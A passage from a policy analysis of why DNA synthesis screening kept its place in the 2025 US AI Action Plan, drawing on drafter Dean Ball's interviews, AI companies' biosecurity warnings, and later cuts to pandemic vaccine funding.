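The rule also looked different from the regulation that the White House wanted to remove, because it restricted whom the government's own grant holders could buy from. Opponents of regulation can accept that more easily than an order to private business. Supporters of screening encouraged this view. In July 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation recommended independent assessments of sellers' screening, calling them a "market-driven" approach that suited American free-market principles.

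Laboratories and DNA sellers bear the cost of biosecurity rules and could have objected to them. Researchers were not in a strong position to do so, because the White House had accused them in a fact sheet of using "subjective interpretation" of past policies to evade oversight. According to FAI, DNA companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to develop voluntary safeguards. Its members had therefore been paying for screening for years, including the considerable expense of having staff review the many false alarms by hand, so they had little to lose from a federal rule.

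Executives of Twist Bioscience and other DNA makers asked for mandatory screening in June 2026, almost a year after the plan, so their letter is evidence of what sellers would accept but not of what the drafters knew in 2025. Still, it suggests a better explanation, that screening was politically easy because the largest firms it affected were already doing it.

The plan's treatment of automated laboratories suggests that low cost to AI companies only partly explains why biosecurity kept its place. Checks on those laboratories' customers would also have cost AI companies nothing, but the White House did not ask for them. It kept an existing rule and did not add a new one, which suggests that the rule appealed in large part because it already existed.

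### A policy that was ready to use

By 2025 DNA screening had a long documented history. NTI traced it back to the industry's voluntary commitments, and Hopkins followed it through to the plan. At each stage officials could start from their predecessors' text.

Ball's description of his job shows why this would have mattered. He concluded that the White House was a poor place to develop new ideas and that a policy adviser had to arrive with them "fully baked". He told Statecraft that he had done most of the research for the plan before he joined. He also said that each heading in the plan had to have between two and six actions that agencies could take immediately with their existing legal powers and money.

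That rule fits what happened to the biosecurity requests well. Agencies can already set conditions on their grants, so the funding requirement qualified. Mandatory screening for buyers without federal money would have needed an act of Congress, and the investments in fast, adaptable defenses that the Center for a New American Security wanted would have needed new appropriations. The plan included the funding requirement and left out the other two. Ball was describing the plan as a whole, so applying his rule to biosecurity is an inference, but the rule explains the pattern without assuming that anyone in the White House objected to the other requests.

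The way Ball collected comments may also have protected the section. He sent each agency only the headings that concerned it, and ran between 20 and 40 of these consultations in parallel. Agencies didn't see the complete text until the end, when he asked them to approve just the parts relevant to them. The other White House offices got the whole plan about a month ahead. A short section on a technical subject could therefore get through unless one of a few offices with a stake in it objected.

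Specialist groups kept attention on biosecurity during the change of administration and adapted their arguments to the new president. In its July paper, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged officials to have Congress write the funding requirement into law, under a heading about ensuring "the Trump Administration's lasting impact". But these groups were few, and IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* counts fewer than 50 people in the world who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, which it calls an "orphan issue". OSTP had also shrunk, from the roughly 150 staff that former employees remembered under Biden to 25 or 30 by Ball's estimate when he left. With so few people involved, the policy probably survived the transition more through documents than through officials who stayed in their jobs.

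Continuity cannot be the whole explanation, because Trump discarded other Biden policies that were just as detailed. The dispute over gain-of-function research gave the White House a reason to revive this one.

### What the drafters have said

80,000 Hours later interviewed Ball and introduced him as the plan's main staff writer. Its host described him as sceptical of most proposals for governing AI, though he takes seriously the possibility that the technology will upend society. Someone with those views might well prefer checking DNA orders to regulating AI models, since the checks reduce the danger whatever the models can do. This is a guess about how his general outlook applied to the plan's page on biosecurity.

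Ball's interviews are more informative about who had control. Within days of the inauguration, OSTP was given the task of writing the plan, and Ball "held the pen" for most of the process. He explained that agencies' comments often conflict and that whoever holds the pen decides between them. Trump had told Kratsios, Ball's superior, to rewrite the screening Framework. After Rubio reorganised the National Security Council in late May, policy work that the council had been sharing passed to OSTP, and anything related to AI went to Ball. The same small office was thus responsible for both the new screening rule and the final wording of the plan that endorsed it. This overlap very probably helped the biosecurity section, but no public record shows that it did.

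Kratsios and Sacks signed the introduction, where they called for "constant vigilance" against misuse and unforeseen risks. Their signatures are weak evidence of their views on biosecurity in particular, because the plan contains more than 90 recommendations.

*Navigating AI Policy*, a Lawfare podcast (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, 2025), discussed a political right divided between people with libertarian views on technology and people who deeply distrust the big technology companies. Ball said he had looked for a way to hold the different coalitions together within these constraints. He similarly told Statecraft that anyone who wants to influence policy should find proposals that get unlike groups "rowing in the same direction".

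DNA screening is a good candidate for such a proposal. Critics of the Wuhan laboratory could support it as a control on reckless biologists, security officials as a defence against terrorism, and AI safety groups as a safeguard that would still work if a model's refusals failed. Libertarians had little reason to object, since it did not apply to AI companies. Ball did not make this argument about screening in those passages, but it follows from the method he described and would explain why screening was hard to remove.

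His account needs some caution because he gave the first interviews as he was leaving, when he had an interest in presenting the plan as a success, and his 75% was an estimate from memory. He then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, which later helped organise the 2026 letter. The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* covers his later move to OpenAI, where he is to build a team on frontier AI policy. Neither job gives him an obvious motive to misstate when he finished a draft.

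### Whether the companies' warnings persuaded the White House

The AI companies had been warning about biological risks since at least 2023, when Amodei predicted that AI might be able to help people make biological weapons within two or three years. In February 2025 OpenAI published a safety assessment of Deep Research, its tool for searching and summarising sources. According to CSIS, the company found that the tool could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. In April it expected them to reach that point soon, and encouraged "broader efforts" to prepare for a world in which knowledge was much less of an obstacle.

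Less than a week later, researchers from SecureBio, MIT and other institutions reported that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Even Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who has generally opposed AI regulation, had accepted that biological weapons deserved special attention. If knowledge was becoming easier to get, controlling the materials was the logical next step, and a White House that listened to the companies could have reached that conclusion without a request from them.

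The two most striking warnings came too late to have started the policy. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter safeguards on 22 May, 17 days after Trump signed EO 14292. OpenAI first treated ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out multi-step tasks, as highly capable in biology on 17 July, six days before the plan came out. Both companies called these measures precautions. Anthropic's decision came while Ball was still negotiating the text, so it might have affected the wording, but OpenAI's could hardly have done more than confirm what the drafters had written.

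OpenAI's assessments of February and April and Anthropic's March submission all preceded the order, so they could have influenced it. The order's content is better evidence of whether they did. Trump justified it with laboratory accidents, foreign research and weak oversight, and did not mention AI. Officials also did not need the companies to connect AI with DNA orders in 2025, because Biden's executive order had made that connection in October 2023, before any of these models existed.

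Ball's experience also suggests that the White House had no special insight into the companies. He said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan* that after four months at the White House, he knew little more than his interviewer about what happened inside the leading AI laboratories. Officials who relied on published assessments would have seen the same cautious wording as everyone else.

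Anthropic has not claimed credit for the screening provisions either. In October, when critics were accusing the company of working against the president's policies, Amodei (2025) published *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, which described where Anthropic and the administration agreed. He mentioned Anthropic's praise for the plan and its support for new energy supplies and AI in healthcare, but not biosecurity. If Anthropic thought its warnings had produced the section, it would have had good reason to mention it then.

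The companies' warnings may still explain why the requirement appears in an AI plan. The AI Action Plan introduces it by saying that AI could open "new pathways for malicious actors" to make pathogens, an idea that is absent from EO 14292 but close to what the companies had been saying. The companies' most likely role, then, was to make an existing rule relevant to AI. That role is plausible but undocumented, and the biosecurity groups had made the same argument to the White House in March.

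### How much of biosecurity survived

The White House kept a narrow part of biosecurity. The 2018 strategy covered natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks. The plan's three actions are all meant to prevent an attack or give warning of one, and none would help the country cope with an outbreak that had already begun.

Even the preventive part was short of money. CSIS pointed out that the administration had asked Congress to cut the budgets of NIST and CAISI, although both were central to the plan. Transformer described CAISI as "notably under-resourced and over-burdened" and expected its biological evaluations to achieve little without more staff and funding.

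Events in 2026 gave some support to these doubts. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* reports that after Anthropic released its Fable model to the public, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards against cyberattacks. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. SecureBio argues that the government had no established process for such decisions, three years after order 14110 and a year after the plan, and that a biological scare would be harder to handle. A model that finds software flaws can do damage directly, but a person with biological advice still needs materials and laboratory skill, so no single test result marks the point where a model becomes biologically dangerous.

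SecureBio wants the government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or uses. It also wants legal protection for developers that submit to testing and fix what the testers find. SecureBio develops such tests, so it would stand to gain. One reader raised a harder problem in a comment on the article, asking how testers could show that a model's higher score makes an amateur more dangerous in a real laboratory and not just better at passing tests.

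Although biosecurity kept its place in the plan, the administration cut funding for pandemic preparedness. In May 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services cancelled its funding for Moderna's bird flu vaccine. On 5 August, 13 days after the plan came out, it announced it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million in total. Developers can design mRNA vaccines quickly once they know a pathogen's genetic sequence, which makes them especially useful against a new or engineered virus. Gerald Parker, who led the White House's work on biosecurity and pandemic response, resigned that summer.

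The White House had promised in EO 14292 to balance preventing catastrophes with "maintaining readiness against biological threats", so these cuts are hard to reconcile with its own policy. They are easier to understand as a product of the same politics, because anger over the pandemic had led to support for stricter control of laboratories, which helped DNA screening, and, in many of the same people, to distrust of the vaccines, which hurt vaccine research. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, justified the August decision by arguing that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu.
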